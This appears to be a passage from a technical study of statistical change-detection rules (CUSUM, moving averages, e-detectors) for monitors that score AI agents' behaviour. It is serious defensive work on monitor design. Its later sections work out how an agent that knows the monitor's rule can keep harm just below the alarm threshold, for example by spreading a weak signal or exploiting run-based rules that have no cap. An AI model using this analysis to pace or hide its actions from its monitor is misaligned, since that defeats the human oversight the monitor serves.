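That changes if the designer caps scores, say at 2, so that higher scores count as 2. Each look can then add at most 1.5 and three looks at most 4.5, so an alarm takes at least four looks when the sum starts at zero. A four-look burst raises an alarm only if its capped scores average at least 1.75. In general, the shortest detectable burst is h divided by the difference between the cap and the allowance, rounded up. Chance evidence left over from earlier looks can shorten it slightly.

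Designers have good reason to cap scores, because real scores take extreme values more often than a bell curve would produce. If one normal look in 500 gives a score of 6, an uncapped CUSUM with h = 5 raises a false alarm at least that often, whatever the calculated γ. Capping removes these alarms by reintroducing a persistence requirement.

Many scores have a maximum that nobody chose. A probability can't exceed 1, so the CUSUM in the first section's table, which added the score minus 0.25 and raised an alarm at 1, could never have gone from zero to an alarm in one look. A flag adds at most 4.38 units, so reaching h = 9.21 takes at least three flags. Knowing that a monitor uses CUSUM is therefore not enough to tell whether it can catch a one-look burst. We also need to know how the most evidence one look can add compares with h.

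### Moving averages and inertia

An exponential moving average (EMA) updates itself by

Mₜ = (1−λ)Mₜ₋₁ + λxₜ,

where xₜ is the new score and λ its weight. With λ = 0.1, the newest score counts for 10%, the one before it for 9%, the next for 8.1%, and so on. Like the sliding-window mean, the EMA carries the past into the present, and neither average has a floor at zero. If earlier scores were very low, harmful ones first have to cancel them. Quality engineers call this *inertia*.

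Inertia matters most for monitors whose scores can go far below the threshold. Many classifiers can report log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), instead of a probability p. Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, −4 means 1.8%, −8 means 0.03% and +6 means 99.8%. Suppose an EMA with λ = 0.1 raises an alarm above 0, and the text has scored a steady −4 until a burst begins in which every look scores +6. The average moves to −3.0, −2.1, −1.29, −0.56 and 0.10, so the alarm comes at the fifth look. From a steady −8, the same burst needs nine looks, nearly double the delay, even though 1.8% and 0.03% both mean "harmless" for most purposes.

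A 16-look mean has the same problem. After m burst looks from a baseline of −4, the window holds m scores of +6 and 16 − m scores of −4. Their sum is 10m − 64, which first becomes positive at the seventh burst look. From a baseline of −8, the sum first becomes positive at the tenth. Some developers train probes of a model's internal activations on sliding-window means of this kind, so the same arithmetic applies to those probes.

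Engineers measure inertia by the largest score that a rule can receive without raising an immediate alarm. The table gives this limit for a single look and the delays for a burst at +6. The CUSUM in the last row adds the scores without subtracting an allowance, and a height of 25 gives it the same delay as the EMA from −4.

| Rule | Looks to alarm from −4 | Looks to alarm from −8 | Single score needed from −4 | Single score needed from −8 |
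|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA, weight 0.1 | 5 | 9 | above 36 | above 72 |
| 16-look mean | 7 | 10 | above 60 | above 120 |
| CUSUM, height 25 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |

Log-odds of 36 correspond to a probability within about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of 1, so in practice a single look cannot trigger an alarm with either average. A burst at +6 that ends one look before the tabulated delay also raises no alarm.

The CUSUM row is the same for both baselines because the floor discards the deficit. Discarding it makes sense if harm can begin at any moment, because an hour of harmless behaviour is then weak evidence about whether harm has begun now. *Change Detection Algorithms* describes CUSUM as a sum over a sliding window of random size, since the window effectively restarts whenever the total returns to zero.

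If scores can be arbitrarily low, the EMA has no finite worst-case delay under Lorden's criterion, although its delay grows slowly as the baseline falls, reaching 13 looks from a baseline of −16. The window mean takes at most 16 looks at +6, because by then every older score has left the window. On typical histories, where the average stays near its usual value, an EMA detects lasting shifts about as fast as CUSUM. Whether inertia matters therefore depends on how often harm follows an unusually calm stretch, and on whether someone can arrange that timing.

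A designer who prefers an average can limit its inertia by setting a floor on scores. If every score below −1 counts as −1, the EMA needs two looks at +6 to cross the threshold from either baseline. But the floor also keeps the average closer to the threshold during normal behaviour, so false alarms become more frequent, and the designer has to measure by how much.

### Scores that depend on each other

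Clustering caused the worst errors in the counting rules, and ignoring it also makes a CUSUM raise too many false alarms. In the earlier example, 1% of normal looks are flags, but half of all flags are followed immediately by another. A designer who assumes independence gives each flag 4.38 units and sets h at log 10,000 = 9.21. Three flags in a row then raise an alarm, and clustered false flags produce three in a row every 798 looks on average. The real γ is therefore at most a twelfth of the intended 10,000.

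The repair is to calculate each look's evidence given the looks before it. Veeravalli and Banerjee report a general result by Lai that with this change, h = log γ again guarantees γ. Suppose that during harm a flag follows another 90% of the time, with an overall rate of 80%, as in the earlier example. A flag after an unflagged look still adds 4.37 units of evidence, because it is rare in normal behaviour. A flag after another flag adds only log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, because flags also cluster in normal behaviour, where one follows another half the time. An unbroken run now needs ten flags to trigger the alarm, while strictly alternating flags still trigger it at the fifth look, since normal behaviour in this model hardly ever produces separate flags so close together. Alternating flags are therefore stronger evidence of harm here than an unbroken run, and a rule that treats runs as the most suspicious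 pattern would be wrong.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends this kind of monitoring for deployed language models. Xie treats a series of interactions as a dependent process and suggests looking for a change in how the score behaves given the past. This is difficult for a guard that rates the whole text after every token. Its log-odds at token 105 already reflect the first 104 tokens, so adding up the log-odds from successive tokens counts the same words repeatedly. Because the guard already accumulates some evidence, a CUSUM applied to its ratings needs a model of how each rating normally depends on the previous one.

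### When the designer does not know what harm looks like

The evidence formula requires the score distribution under harm, which a designer of an AI monitor rarely knows. The next table shows how a wrong guess affects detection delay. Every rule tests only for increases in the score and has γ = 10,000 on independent, normally distributed scores. The entries are approximate average delays for lasting shifts of different sizes, with the sizes given in standard deviations.

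| True shift | One flag (above 3.72) | Two flags in a row (above 2.32) | CUSUM built for 0.25 | CUSUM built for 1 | CUSUM built for the true shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3,800 | 2,800 | 153 | 525 | 153 |
| 0.5 | 1,550 | 890 | 58 | 73 | 49 |
| 1 | 305 | 127 | 26 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 23 | 10 | 12 | 5.6 | 4.6 |

A CUSUM designed for the wrong shift still beats both flag rules almost everywhere in the table. The serious mistake is to expect stronger harm than actually occurs. If the true shift is below the allowance, which is half the shift the designer expected, the total tends to fall even during harm and reaches h only by chance. This is why the first row shows 525 looks.

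The same row also shows what happens to false alarms when harmless changes raise the baseline. Suppose normal scores rise by a quarter of a standard deviation after deployment because users write differently from the people in the test data. The CUSUM built for a shift of one would raise a false alarm every 525 looks instead of every 10,000, and the one built for a shift of 0.25 would raise one every 153. The single-flag rule would raise one only every 3,800 looks. A CUSUM is good at detecting small lasting changes, including harmless drift in the baseline. This is a serious objection to deploying one with a fixed baseline, given how far false-flag rates moved between datasets in the studies by Gao and others.

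When the harmful distribution is unknown, one option is to build the CUSUM for the least detectable harm that still matters, which in this example means using the column for 0.25. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) proves that, under certain conditions, a design of this kind is optimal against the worst case in a class of distributions, and bounds how much slower it is than a correctly specified CUSUM. This robust design keeps Page's simple update. Lorden proposed re-estimating the harmful distribution from the data at every look and using the best-fitting one. For a standard family of distributions, this achieves a delay of about (log γ)/D whatever the true shift, as γ becomes large. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that Lorden's method has no simple update and has to keep going back over past scores, although versions with a limited window exist. They add that at moderate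 false-alarm rates the robust design can be considerably faster than Lorden's method for some shifts.

### E-detectors

These methods all assume a known model of normal scores, or at least a family of models. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) weakens that assumption. Its guarantee for γ holds at any finite value, not just in the limit, and does not require the distribution of scores to have a particular shape.

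The idea extends the gambler's stake behind Lorden's formula. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and the designer assumes only that on normal behaviour the expected next score never exceeds 0.1, whatever came before. Before each look, the designer places a new imaginary bet of one unit on harm. Each score x from then on multiplies the bet by 1 + 5(x − 0.1), so a score of 0.9 makes it five times as large and a score of 0 halves it. On normal behaviour, no bet can grow on average. After τ looks the designer has staked τ units, so the bets together are worth at most τ on average. If the monitor raises an alarm only when the bets total at least γ, the average number of looks before a false alarm must be at least γ. With γ = 10,000 and no earlier bets, a steady score of 0.9 raises an alarm at the sixth look.

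Such a guarantee also sets a minimum length for bursts that a rule can be sure to catch. The assumption allows normal behaviour in which each look independently scores 1 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise. By the formula for consecutive flags, three scores of 1 in a row then occur every 1,110 looks on average, and four in a row every 11,110. Any rule that always raises an alarm after three scores of 1 therefore falls short of the guaranteed average of 10,000 looks between false alarms. A rule that meets the guarantee can't be sure to catch a three-look burst, even if every score in it is 1. If false flags cluster and the expected next score can be as high as 0.5, the same argument raises the minimum from four looks to thirteen.

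The factor of 5 in the bet was arbitrary, and the best value depends on how strong the harm is. The review *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that a weighted mixture of e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so a designer can run several bets at once without weakening the false-alarm guarantee. With ten bets of equal weight, the best one has to grow ten times larger than it would alone to raise an alarm, which takes only log 10 = 2.3 extra units of evidence. Researchers have since applied the underlying bets, called e-processes, to the steps of AI agents.

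Shin and colleagues also derive explicit upper limits on the worst average delay. These depend on how far harmful behaviour differs from everything the designer has classed as normal. In the example, if harm keeps the expected score at or below 0.1, the bets are not expected to gain and no limit on the delay applies. Even when a limit applies, the monitor may miss harm that stops before the bets have grown.

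## Theory for signals that are brief or come and go

Lorden's criterion, under which CUSUM is optimal, ranks rules by how long they take to raise an alarm after harm begins. It assumes that the harm never stops, so evidence keeps arriving until the alarm. A burst may end before enough evidence has arrived to raise an alarm. If a CUSUM needs 15 looks on average to raise an alarm and the burst lasts eight, its running total tends to fall from the ninth look on.

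As with rules that count flags, the average delay is a poor guide to how many short bursts a rule will catch.

### Counting late alarms as misses

*Sequential Detection of Transient Changes* (2012) treats an alarm that comes after the signal has disappeared as a miss. Whether that is right depends on what the alarm is for. In *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022), Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky note that a late alarm can still be useful for air pollution, but not for an attack that has already hit its target. They add a third case, in which the change lasts a long time but the alarm has to come within a deadline. A late alarm is also no use in a monitor meant to stop an agent from sending out a password, but it is still useful in one that only selects finished sessions for human review.

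When a late alarm counts as a miss, the best rule minimizes the worst-case probability of missing the burst. The worst case covers every possible starting time and, in stricter versions, every possible history of scores. The designer also limits the probability of a false alarm in any period of a given length. Nikiforov (2024), in *Reliable detection of unknown transient change profile by the FMA test*, gives an aircraft navigation example in which the alarm must come within six seconds of a fault and the false-alarm limit applies to a 150-second phase of flight. For a chatbot guard, the natural period for this limit is one answer.

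This limit is stricter than requiring a large γ. Sokolov and colleagues prove this with an artificial monitor that stays silent for a fixed time and then raises alarms readily. If the silence lasts 10,000 looks, γ is above 10,000, yet a false alarm is almost certain soon after it ends. For rules whose false alarms are about equally likely at any time, the two measures can be converted into each other. For example, a 1% chance of a false alarm in any 100 looks corresponds to γ ≈ 9,950.

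### When only the first look counts

The shortest deadline is a single look. For this case, Moustakides (2014) proves in *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test* that the best rule is the single-look rule, called the Shewhart test. It raises an alarm whenever the evidence from the current look exceeds a fixed threshold, set so that one normal look in γ exceeds it. If looks are independent, earlier ones contain no information about whether harm has begun now, so using them doesn't improve the rule.

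The proof extends to scores whose distributions change in a known way from one look to the next. The threshold must then change too, so that the guard is equally likely to catch harm whenever it begins. A guard whose scores spread more widely late in an answer would need a different threshold there.

Moustakides also shows that the single-look rule and CUSUM are the same rule when harm is strong enough for the chosen γ. This holds up to γ = 1,000 for a shift of 6.2 standard deviations, but only up to about γ = 15 for a shift of three standard deviations. A γ of 15 allows far too many false alarms for most monitors.

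### A window as long as the burst

*Detecting a Suddenly Arriving Dynamic Profile* (Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov, 2017) starts from a windowed CUSUM for bursts with a known length of several looks. This test considers only the last L looks as possible starts of the harm, where L is the length of the burst, and it can use a different threshold for each. When Guépié and colleagues optimised these thresholds, all but one became infinite. This left a *finite moving average test*, which adds up the evidence from the last L looks and compares the sum with one threshold. It is the sliding-window mean again, with evidence in place of raw scores.

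The other thresholds drop out because the upper bound on the probability of a miss depends only on the threshold for the whole burst. If the monitor misses an L-look burst, the sum over all L looks must have stayed below that threshold. Alarms on shorter stretches would add false alarms without lowering that bound. The result is optimal only among windowed rules of this kind, and only for these bounds rather than the exact probabilities.

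A window shorter than the burst leaves out some of the evidence, and a longer one includes normal looks from before the burst. If the window is as long as the burst, it contains only the burst at the last harmful look. Earlier scores, however low, have no effect at that look, so the inertia seen with moving averages disappears.

In *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection Applied to GNSS*, Egea-Roca, Seco-Granados and colleagues (2017) also choose the moving average, reasoning from two extremes. The single-look rule is best when the alarm has to come at the first look, and CUSUM, which can use all past looks, is best when harm never ends. They argue that between these extremes, the rule should use as many looks as the deadline allows. They tested this on simulated faults in satellite navigation signals, with a million runs, a deadline of six looks and a limit on false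 alarms over 60 or 300 looks. The moving average missed fewer faults than CUSUM, the windowed CUSUM or the single-look rule.

Their limits on misses and false alarms also give a simple estimate of how long a burst must last to be caught reliably. Suppose scores are independent and normally distributed, and the chance of a false alarm in any 100 looks may be at most 1%. To raise an alarm, the window's mean must then exceed its normal value by 3.72 of its own standard deviations. A burst of *strength* μ raises each score by μ standard deviations. If it fills a window of L looks, it raises the window's mean by μ√L of the mean's standard deviations. Catching 95% of bursts requires μ√L to be at least 3.72 + 1.64 = 5.36, so the burst must last at least 29/μ² looks. This is 29 looks at strength 1, eight at strength 2 and four at strength 3. At strength 1, a 14-look burst would be caught about half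 the time.

Some monitors score activity in separate blocks, such as every ten actions an agent takes. A burst can then straddle two blocks and fill neither. *Two Strategies in Transient Change Detection* (Egea-Roca, Guépié and colleagues, 2022) finds that for normally distributed scores and rare false alarms, the best block is about half as long as the burst. The burst then covers at least one whole block wherever it begins. The paper treats the moving average as the benchmark for such tests, but notes that nobody has proved it optimal.

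Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, prove that the best memory is exactly as long as the deadline when performance is averaged over starting times instead of judged by the worst case. Their rule combines the evidence for every starting point that could still lead to an alarm in time, and its threshold depends on the most recent scores. They compared it with older rules in simulations where harm raised scores by one standard deviation and only an alarm within two looks counted. With 100 looks between false alarms and the least favourable of five starting times, their rule succeeded 19.2% of the time, the single-look rule 17.6% and CUSUM 9.9%. In another simulation, no single look could make harm more than five times as likely. As with capped scores, CUSUM then needed more evidence than two looks could supply, and its success rate fell almost to zero as false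 alarms became rarer.

CUSUM's delay formula, (log γ)/D, also gives a minimum length for bursts. Tajer and Heydari prove that if the deadline stays a fixed proportion above this value as γ grows, a window with a constant threshold catches nearly every burst once γ is large enough. If the deadline stays fixed while γ grows, the chance of catching a burst may approach zero. Making false alarms rarer can therefore cause a monitor to miss bursts, whereas it only delays the detection of lasting harm.

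### Bursts of unknown length

Designers rarely know how long a burst will last. Sokolov and colleagues derive a rule for each level of knowledge about its length by asking which start and end would best explain the scores so far. The rule is the moving average if the designer knows the length, the windowed CUSUM if they know only a maximum, and the ordinary CUSUM if they know neither. CUSUM is therefore a reasonable choice for bursts of unknown length, although its optimality proof doesn't cover them.

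They compared these rules on bursts of strength 1 that lasted five to ten looks, with every length equally likely. The windowed CUSUM used a window of ten looks, the longest possible burst, and the moving average used a window of five, the shortest. The table shows their improved moving average, which can raise an alarm from the first look, with thresholds adjusted for the shorter sums. The usual version can't raise an alarm until its window has filled, which matters for monitors that restart with each short session. The table gives the share of bursts caught while they lasted, for the least favourable starting time. The values of γ are approximate conversions.

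| False-alarm chance in any 10 looks | Approximate γ | CUSUM | Windowed CUSUM | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 74.2% | 74.4% | 76.7% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 36.6% | 39.5% | 41.8% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 12.9% | 17.3% | 16.7% |

The choice of rule changes the share of bursts missed by a few percentage points, while the false-alarm limit changes it by about sixty. At γ = 10,000, every rule misses more than four bursts in five. This is consistent with the roughly 15 looks a CUSUM needs to detect a lasting shift of the same size, since none of these bursts lasts longer than ten.

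In *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points*, Tartakovsky, Berenkov and colleagues (2021) derive an exactly optimal rule by assuming that a burst has the same chance of ending after every look. The rule is a CUSUM that subtracts a small constant from the evidence at each look, such as log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105 when bursts last ten looks on average. The correction hardly matters in practice, since the ordinary CUSUM caught only slightly fewer bursts in their simulations, usually by less than one percentage point.

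Whether this modified CUSUM or the moving average is better depends on how much burst length varies. The comparison used bursts of strength 1.2, a window of ten looks and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in any 20 looks. When burst lengths were random and averaged ten looks, the modified CUSUM caught 35% of bursts and the moving average caught 31%. When every burst lasted exactly ten looks, the modified CUSUM caught 47% and the moving average caught 55%.

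### Four rules with the same false-alarm rate

The next table compares four rules on bursts of three looks and on a signal that alternates between harmful and normal looks, starting with a harmful one. Scores are independent and normally distributed, and every rule has γ = 10,000. The burst columns give the approximate chance of an alarm before the burst ends. The last column gives the average number of looks until an alarm if the signal keeps alternating.

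| Rule | Burst, strength 3 | Burst, strength 2 | Alternating, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score above 3.72 | 55% | 12% | 7.5 looks |
| Three in a row above 1.67 | 75% | 25% | 53 looks |
| Mean of last three above 2.13 | 93% | 42% | 6 to 7 looks |
| CUSUM built for the true strength | 90% | 33% | 6.5 looks |

No rule could do much better on the bursts. With a constant false-alarm rate, γ = 10,000 allows a 0.03% chance of a false alarm in any three looks. At that false-alarm chance, the best possible statistical test of whether three given looks are harmful catches 96% of bursts at strength 3 and 51% at strength 2. A designer who needs to catch more of the weaker bursts has to accept more false alarms or find a monitor that separates harmful from normal scores more clearly.

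The three-in-a-row rule beats the single-look rule on these bursts because its threshold is much lower and the bursts last exactly the three looks it requires. If a burst of strength 3 lasts only two looks, the rule also needs a false flag to complete the run, and its chance of detecting the burst falls from 75% to about 4%. The single-look rule has a 42% chance of detecting the same two-look burst.

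The debounced rule eventually reacts to the alternating signal only because its low threshold flags about one normal look in 21, and such a false flag sometimes fills the gap between two harmful looks. If false flags were rarer, the rule would take much longer to react.

CUSUM handles the alternation well in this example because the harmful looks are strong. When half the looks are harmful, the average score rises by half the full shift. This equals the allowance CUSUM subtracts at each look, so the total doesn't tend to rise. At strength 3, two or three high scores are still enough to raise an alarm. At strength 1, the total has to reach the alarm threshold by chance, which takes about 73 looks. A CUSUM built for a shift of 0.5, the average over harmful and normal looks, takes about 49. If fewer than half the looks are harmful, the total of a CUSUM built for their full strength tends to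 fall, and building it for the average helps more.

Repeated bursts also give a monitor more chances to raise an alarm. Tajer and Heydari's model includes several separate bursts, and a rule that misses one can still catch the next. If a rule has an independent 12% chance of catching each burst, it has about a 72% chance of catching at least one of ten. That is useful if each burst does a little damage and an alarm stops the rest, but it helps little if the first burst can do all the harm.

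### The cost of a wrong length or strength

A moving average needs a good estimate of how long the burst lasts, as *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) also notes. If the designer of the three-look window had expected ten-look bursts and averaged over ten looks, the chance of catching a three-look burst of strength 3 would fall from 93% to about 24% at the same γ. The burst would add the same amount to the sum, but seven normal looks would add noise. Even a window one look too long can miss many bursts. If the burst lasts only two looks, the three-look window catches 41%, while the CUSUM from the table catches about 66%. CUSUM does better because it has no fixed window.

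The modified CUSUM needs an estimate of the signal's strength. For normally distributed scores with a raised average, the moving average doesn't, because it only adds up the scores and compares the sum with a threshold set on normal behaviour. Tartakovsky and colleagues tested both on bursts of random length that lasted ten looks on average. A modified CUSUM built for strength 2 caught 61% of bursts of that strength, compared with 52% for the moving average. When the true strength was 1, it caught 17% and the moving average caught 25%. A modified CUSUM built for strength 1.2 was a better compromise, catching 22% of the weak bursts and 58% of the strong ones.

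Building a CUSUM for weak harm reduces detection more when bursts are shorter. At γ = 10,000, a CUSUM built for strength 1 catches only about 53% of three-look bursts of strength 3, compared with 90% for one built for strength 3. It catches about 5% of three-look bursts of strength 2, while CUSUMs built for strength 2 or 3 both catch about a third. This happens because a CUSUM built for weak harm needs evidence from many looks to raise an alarm. The serious mistake for lasting harm was to build for a signal stronger than the real one, but for three-look bursts it is to build for a weaker one, so building for the weakest harm that matters gives poor protection against short bursts.

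Harm may also vary in strength during a burst. A moving average can weight the positions in its window to match an expected pattern. Nikiforov shows that the limit on misses then depends on how closely the real pattern follows the expected one. If the pattern is unknown, the rule can add up squared scores instead, which makes it respond equally to all patterns with the same total energy. On the three-look burst of strength 3, this lowers the chance of detection from 93% to about 80%. Squaring also makes the rule raise alarms on unusually low scores, which would be false alarms for most safety monitors.

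## Limits when the monitored agent knows the rule

An agent that knows the monitor's rule and its γ can adapt to them, so the detection rates calculated so far may not apply to it. A designer can still work out how much harm the agent could do without triggering an alarm.

For a CUSUM, the answer takes one line of algebra. At each look, the running total changes by the score minus the allowance a, and the floor at zero can only push the total up. After T looks, it is therefore at least the sum of the scores minus aT. If the monitor has stayed silent, the total is still below the alarm height h, so

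x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T < h + aT.

With h = 5, a = 0.5 and T = 100, the scores sum to less than 55. This cap does not depend on probabilities, so the looks need not be independent or the scores normally distributed, and it holds even against an agent that can foresee every score. The same reasoning applies to every stretch within the hundred looks, so each score is below 5.5 and any ten in a row sum to less than 10.

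Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues (2011), in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, derive the same cap for a CUSUM that monitors sensors in an industrial plant. They assume the attacker knows the monitor's settings, its model of the plant and the controller's commands. Each score is the gap between a sensor's reading and the model's prediction, so the cap directly limits how far false readings can stray from that prediction.

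A rule that requires three flags in a row puts no such cap on the total score, because two of every three looks can score arbitrarily high without raising an alarm. Even if scores can't exceed 1 and the flagging threshold is 0.5, 100 looks can total 83.5 out of a possible 100 without an alarm.

The table compares the caps for rules that all have γ = 10,000 when scores are independent and normally distributed. Scores are in standard deviations above the normal average.

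| Rule | 1 look | 10 looks | 100 looks | 1,000 looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score above 3.72 | 3.7 | 37 | 372 | 3,720 |
| Two in a row above 2.32 | no cap | no cap | no cap | no cap |
| CUSUM built for strength 1 | 7.9 | 12 | 57 | 507 |
| CUSUM built for strength 0.25 | 22 | 23 | 34 | 147 |

The single-look rule has the lowest cap for one or two looks. The CUSUM built for strength 1 has the lowest cap for three to 38 looks, and the CUSUM built for strength 0.25 has the lowest beyond that. A sliding-window mean caps the total score in each full window, but it caps a single look only if scores have a floor. Otherwise, low scores elsewhere in the window can offset a high one.

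These caps describe the worst case, in which even the random variation in the scores favours the agent, though it usually doesn't. On average, a steady signal that would add 57 over 100 looks triggers an alarm from the CUSUM built for strength 1 after about 50 looks. If the agent can choose its signal's strength but can't control the noise, the designer can calculate a limit on average harm.

### Signals that shrink as γ grows

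Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, calculate this limit for a monitor that observes its signal continuously. Normal behaviour is pure noise, and harm adds a constant upward drift μ. The adversary knows γ and chooses μ accordingly. The monitor runs a CUSUM built for exactly that μ, which gives it the smallest possible worst-case delay. The results are therefore limits on every rule, including rules whose designers know how strong the harm will be. Two exact formulas connect the quantities:

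γ = (2/μ²)(eʰ − h − 1) and delay = (2/μ²)(e⁻ʰ + h − 1).

The first gives the height h needed for a chosen γ, and the second then gives the delay. Ramtin and colleagues call the adversary *covert* if the delay grows in proportion to γ, rather than to log γ as in Lorden's formula. A delay close to γ is about what chance alone would produce, so the monitor hardly responds to the harm.

The adversary is covert if its signal strength μ shrinks at least as fast as 1/√γ, where γ is the average number of looks between false alarms. At μ = 1/√γ, the detection delay is about 0.563γ. For γ = 10,000, μ is 0.01 and the delay is about 5,600 looks. Lorden's formula would give 184,000 looks, which is impossible because the monitor raises a false alarm every 10,000 looks on average.

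Ramtin and colleagues proved the corresponding result for separate, independent looks in 2026. The outcome depends on the product γD, where D is the average evidence per look:

- If γD grows without limit as γ increases, the delay is approximately log(γD)/D.
- If γD approaches a fixed positive value, the delay is a fixed fraction of γ.
- If γD approaches zero, the delay is almost all of γ.

When scores follow a bell curve, the theory covers harm that raises their average, their spread or both. A change in spread matters for monitors that score unusual behaviour in either direction.

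A long detection delay does not necessarily mean great damage. *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes maximum damage in this model as a delay of the same order as γ, but an agent whose signal is weak enough to cause that delay may do very little harm per look. Ramtin and colleagues therefore measure damage as the delay multiplied by a function of the signal's strength. In the continuous-time paper, this measure is μ times the delay, or the total amount by which harm raises the scores before the alarm. The next table applies their formulas to two values of γ.

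| Signal strength | Delay, γ = 10,000 | Total damage | Delay, γ = 1,000,000 | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 61 | 1,500 | 150 |
| 0.03 | 2,560 | 77 | 11,400 | 342 |
| 0.01 | 5,640 | 56 | 60,500 | 605 |
| 0.003 | 8,270 | 25 | 256,000 | 767 |

The agent does little total damage when its signal is strong, because the alarm comes quickly, and when its signal is very weak, because it does little harm per look. Ramtin and colleagues show that the maximum, which falls between these extremes, is of order √γ. Their formulas give about 0.77√γ, which is 77 for γ = 10,000 and 770 for γ = 1,000,000.

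The square root arises because the random parts of the scores over γ looks have a sum with standard deviation √γ, so a total shift of similar size is hard to distinguish from chance. The same law appears in research on hidden radio transmissions. *LPD Communication* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), whose title abbreviates "low probability of detection", cites an earlier proof that a sender can hide at most on the order of √n bits in n uses of a noisy channel.

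### What a longer γ costs

Designers often increase γ because reviewers can't keep up with the false alarms. Raising γ from 10,000 to 1,000,000 delays detection of a signal of strength 1 by only nine more looks, so a designer who tests only strong signals will see little added delay, even though the largest possible total damage grows tenfold.

That result applies to a monitor tuned to the signal's strength. A rule with fixed settings does worse. The next table gives the largest average total before an alarm across all steady signals of strength 1 or less, again with independent, normally distributed scores.

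| Rule | Largest total, γ = 10,000 | Largest total, γ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM built for the true strength | 77 | 770 |
| CUSUM built for strength 0.25 | 126 | 5,600 |
| CUSUM built for strength 1 | 290 | 16,700 |
| Two flags in a row | 720 | 56,000 |
| One flag | 960 | 76,000 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer multiplies the worst total by about 45 to 80 for the fixed rules, which is much closer to proportional growth than to square-root growth. A fixed rule responds so little to signals far weaker than those it was built for that almost all of any increase in γ becomes extra detection delay. Requiring two flags in a row, with the threshold lowered to keep γ the same, reduces the worst total by only about a quarter from the single-flag rule's. A CUSUM built for weak signals reduces it much more, but its cap on a single look is six times as high (see the first table).

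A more accurate monitor also lowers the limit. If a designer halves the noise in the scores, the same harmful behaviour measures twice as many standard deviations, and the worst-case total harm falls by half. For a CUSUM tuned to the signal's strength, halving the noise is as effective as cutting γ to a quarter, without the extra false alarms that a lower γ causes.

Huang and colleagues describe the choice of γ as a game but do not solve it. The listener chooses a γ that balances the harm from false alarms against the amount a sender could transmit unnoticed, and the sender responds. The best γ depends partly on how much harm a false alarm does, which can be very little. In a simulated chemical reactor, Cárdenas and colleagues had the controller switch to predicted readings whenever the monitor raised an alarm. With thresholds at a tenth of their usual values, the monitor raised 220 false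 alarms in 1,000 runs of 40 hours. The pressure never exceeded 2,794 kilopascals, compared with 2,757 in runs without alarms and a safety limit of 3,000. A designer can use a much shorter γ when false alarms do this little harm than when every alarm shuts down a service.

### Rating monitors by the largest undetected effect

Control engineers have turned this kind of limit into a way of testing monitors. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) start from a problem with the usual evaluation, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies, using the same attacks throughout. If attackers instead adapt to each threshold and stay below it, the detection rate is zero at every threshold, and evaluators can't use the plot to tell a good monitor from a bad one.

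Urbina and colleagues plot the largest effect an undetected attacker can have per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. At the same false-alarm rate, the better monitor is the one that lets an undetected attacker do less harm. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) similarly compares CUSUM with a memoryless detector on false-alarm rates and on how far attacks can degrade a system.

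Urbina and colleagues tested their measure in a room-sized water treatment plant. One tank was meant to stop filling at 0.8 metres and overflowed at 1.1, so an attacker who falsified the level sensor had to create an error of 0.3 metres to cause a spill. Across 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each, a single-look test allowed large spills unless its threshold was so low that it raised many false alarms. A CUSUM with 170 minutes between false alarms prevented all spills. That interval is a rough estimate because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, with about three false alarms. The advantage of CUSUM over single-look tests is better supported because it also appeared in data from a working water utility with more than 100 controllers and in simulations of a power grid.

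The utility data also show the separate effects of the CUSUM's two settings, the alarm height h and the allowance a. Raising a single-look threshold lets an attacker falsify more at every step. Raising the CUSUM's alarm height adds to the total only once, after which the allowance limits each further step, so it made little difference in these tests. This result is consistent with the growth in damage calculated above because the attacks lasted only ten minutes, whereas Ramtin and colleagues' adversary continues until the first alarm. For an agent whose sessions always end after 100 looks, the cap of h + aT may be the more useful guarantee, and lengthening γ raises it only slightly.

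In another part of the treatment plant, no setting prevented damage indefinitely. The attacker tried to lower the water's pH below 5, which is acidic enough to damage the filters. Doing this undetected took more than five minutes with the best of three models for predicting the pH, and less than three minutes with the other two. A guaranteed delay of this kind helps only if something else intervenes before it ends.

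For a simulated reactor, Cárdenas and colleagues set the monitor's thresholds high enough to avoid any false alarms in 1,000 runs. Even undetected attacks lasting 20 hours did not push the pressure above the safety limit, because the reactor responds slowly and its controllers compensate for disturbances. Cárdenas and colleagues caution that many large plants are less resilient.

### Knowledge of the rule and control over the scores

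All these limits assume an opponent that knows the monitor's rule. Cárdenas and colleagues concede that such an attacker may be unrealistic in some settings, but they want a guarantee that covers many kinds of attack. Experiments can show whether current AI agents notice monitoring at all, but the worst-case limits hold either way, because an agent that knows less can't do better than one that knows the rule.

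Keeping γ secret might make the worst case less likely, but it adds little protection in the model of Ramtin and colleagues. At γ = 10,000, every signal strength from 0.01 to 0.1 produces a total of at least 56, compared with a maximum of 77. An adversary with a poor estimate of γ could therefore still achieve most of that maximum. Huang and colleagues also assume that the sender knows γ, and they leave the effect of inaccurate knowledge to later research.

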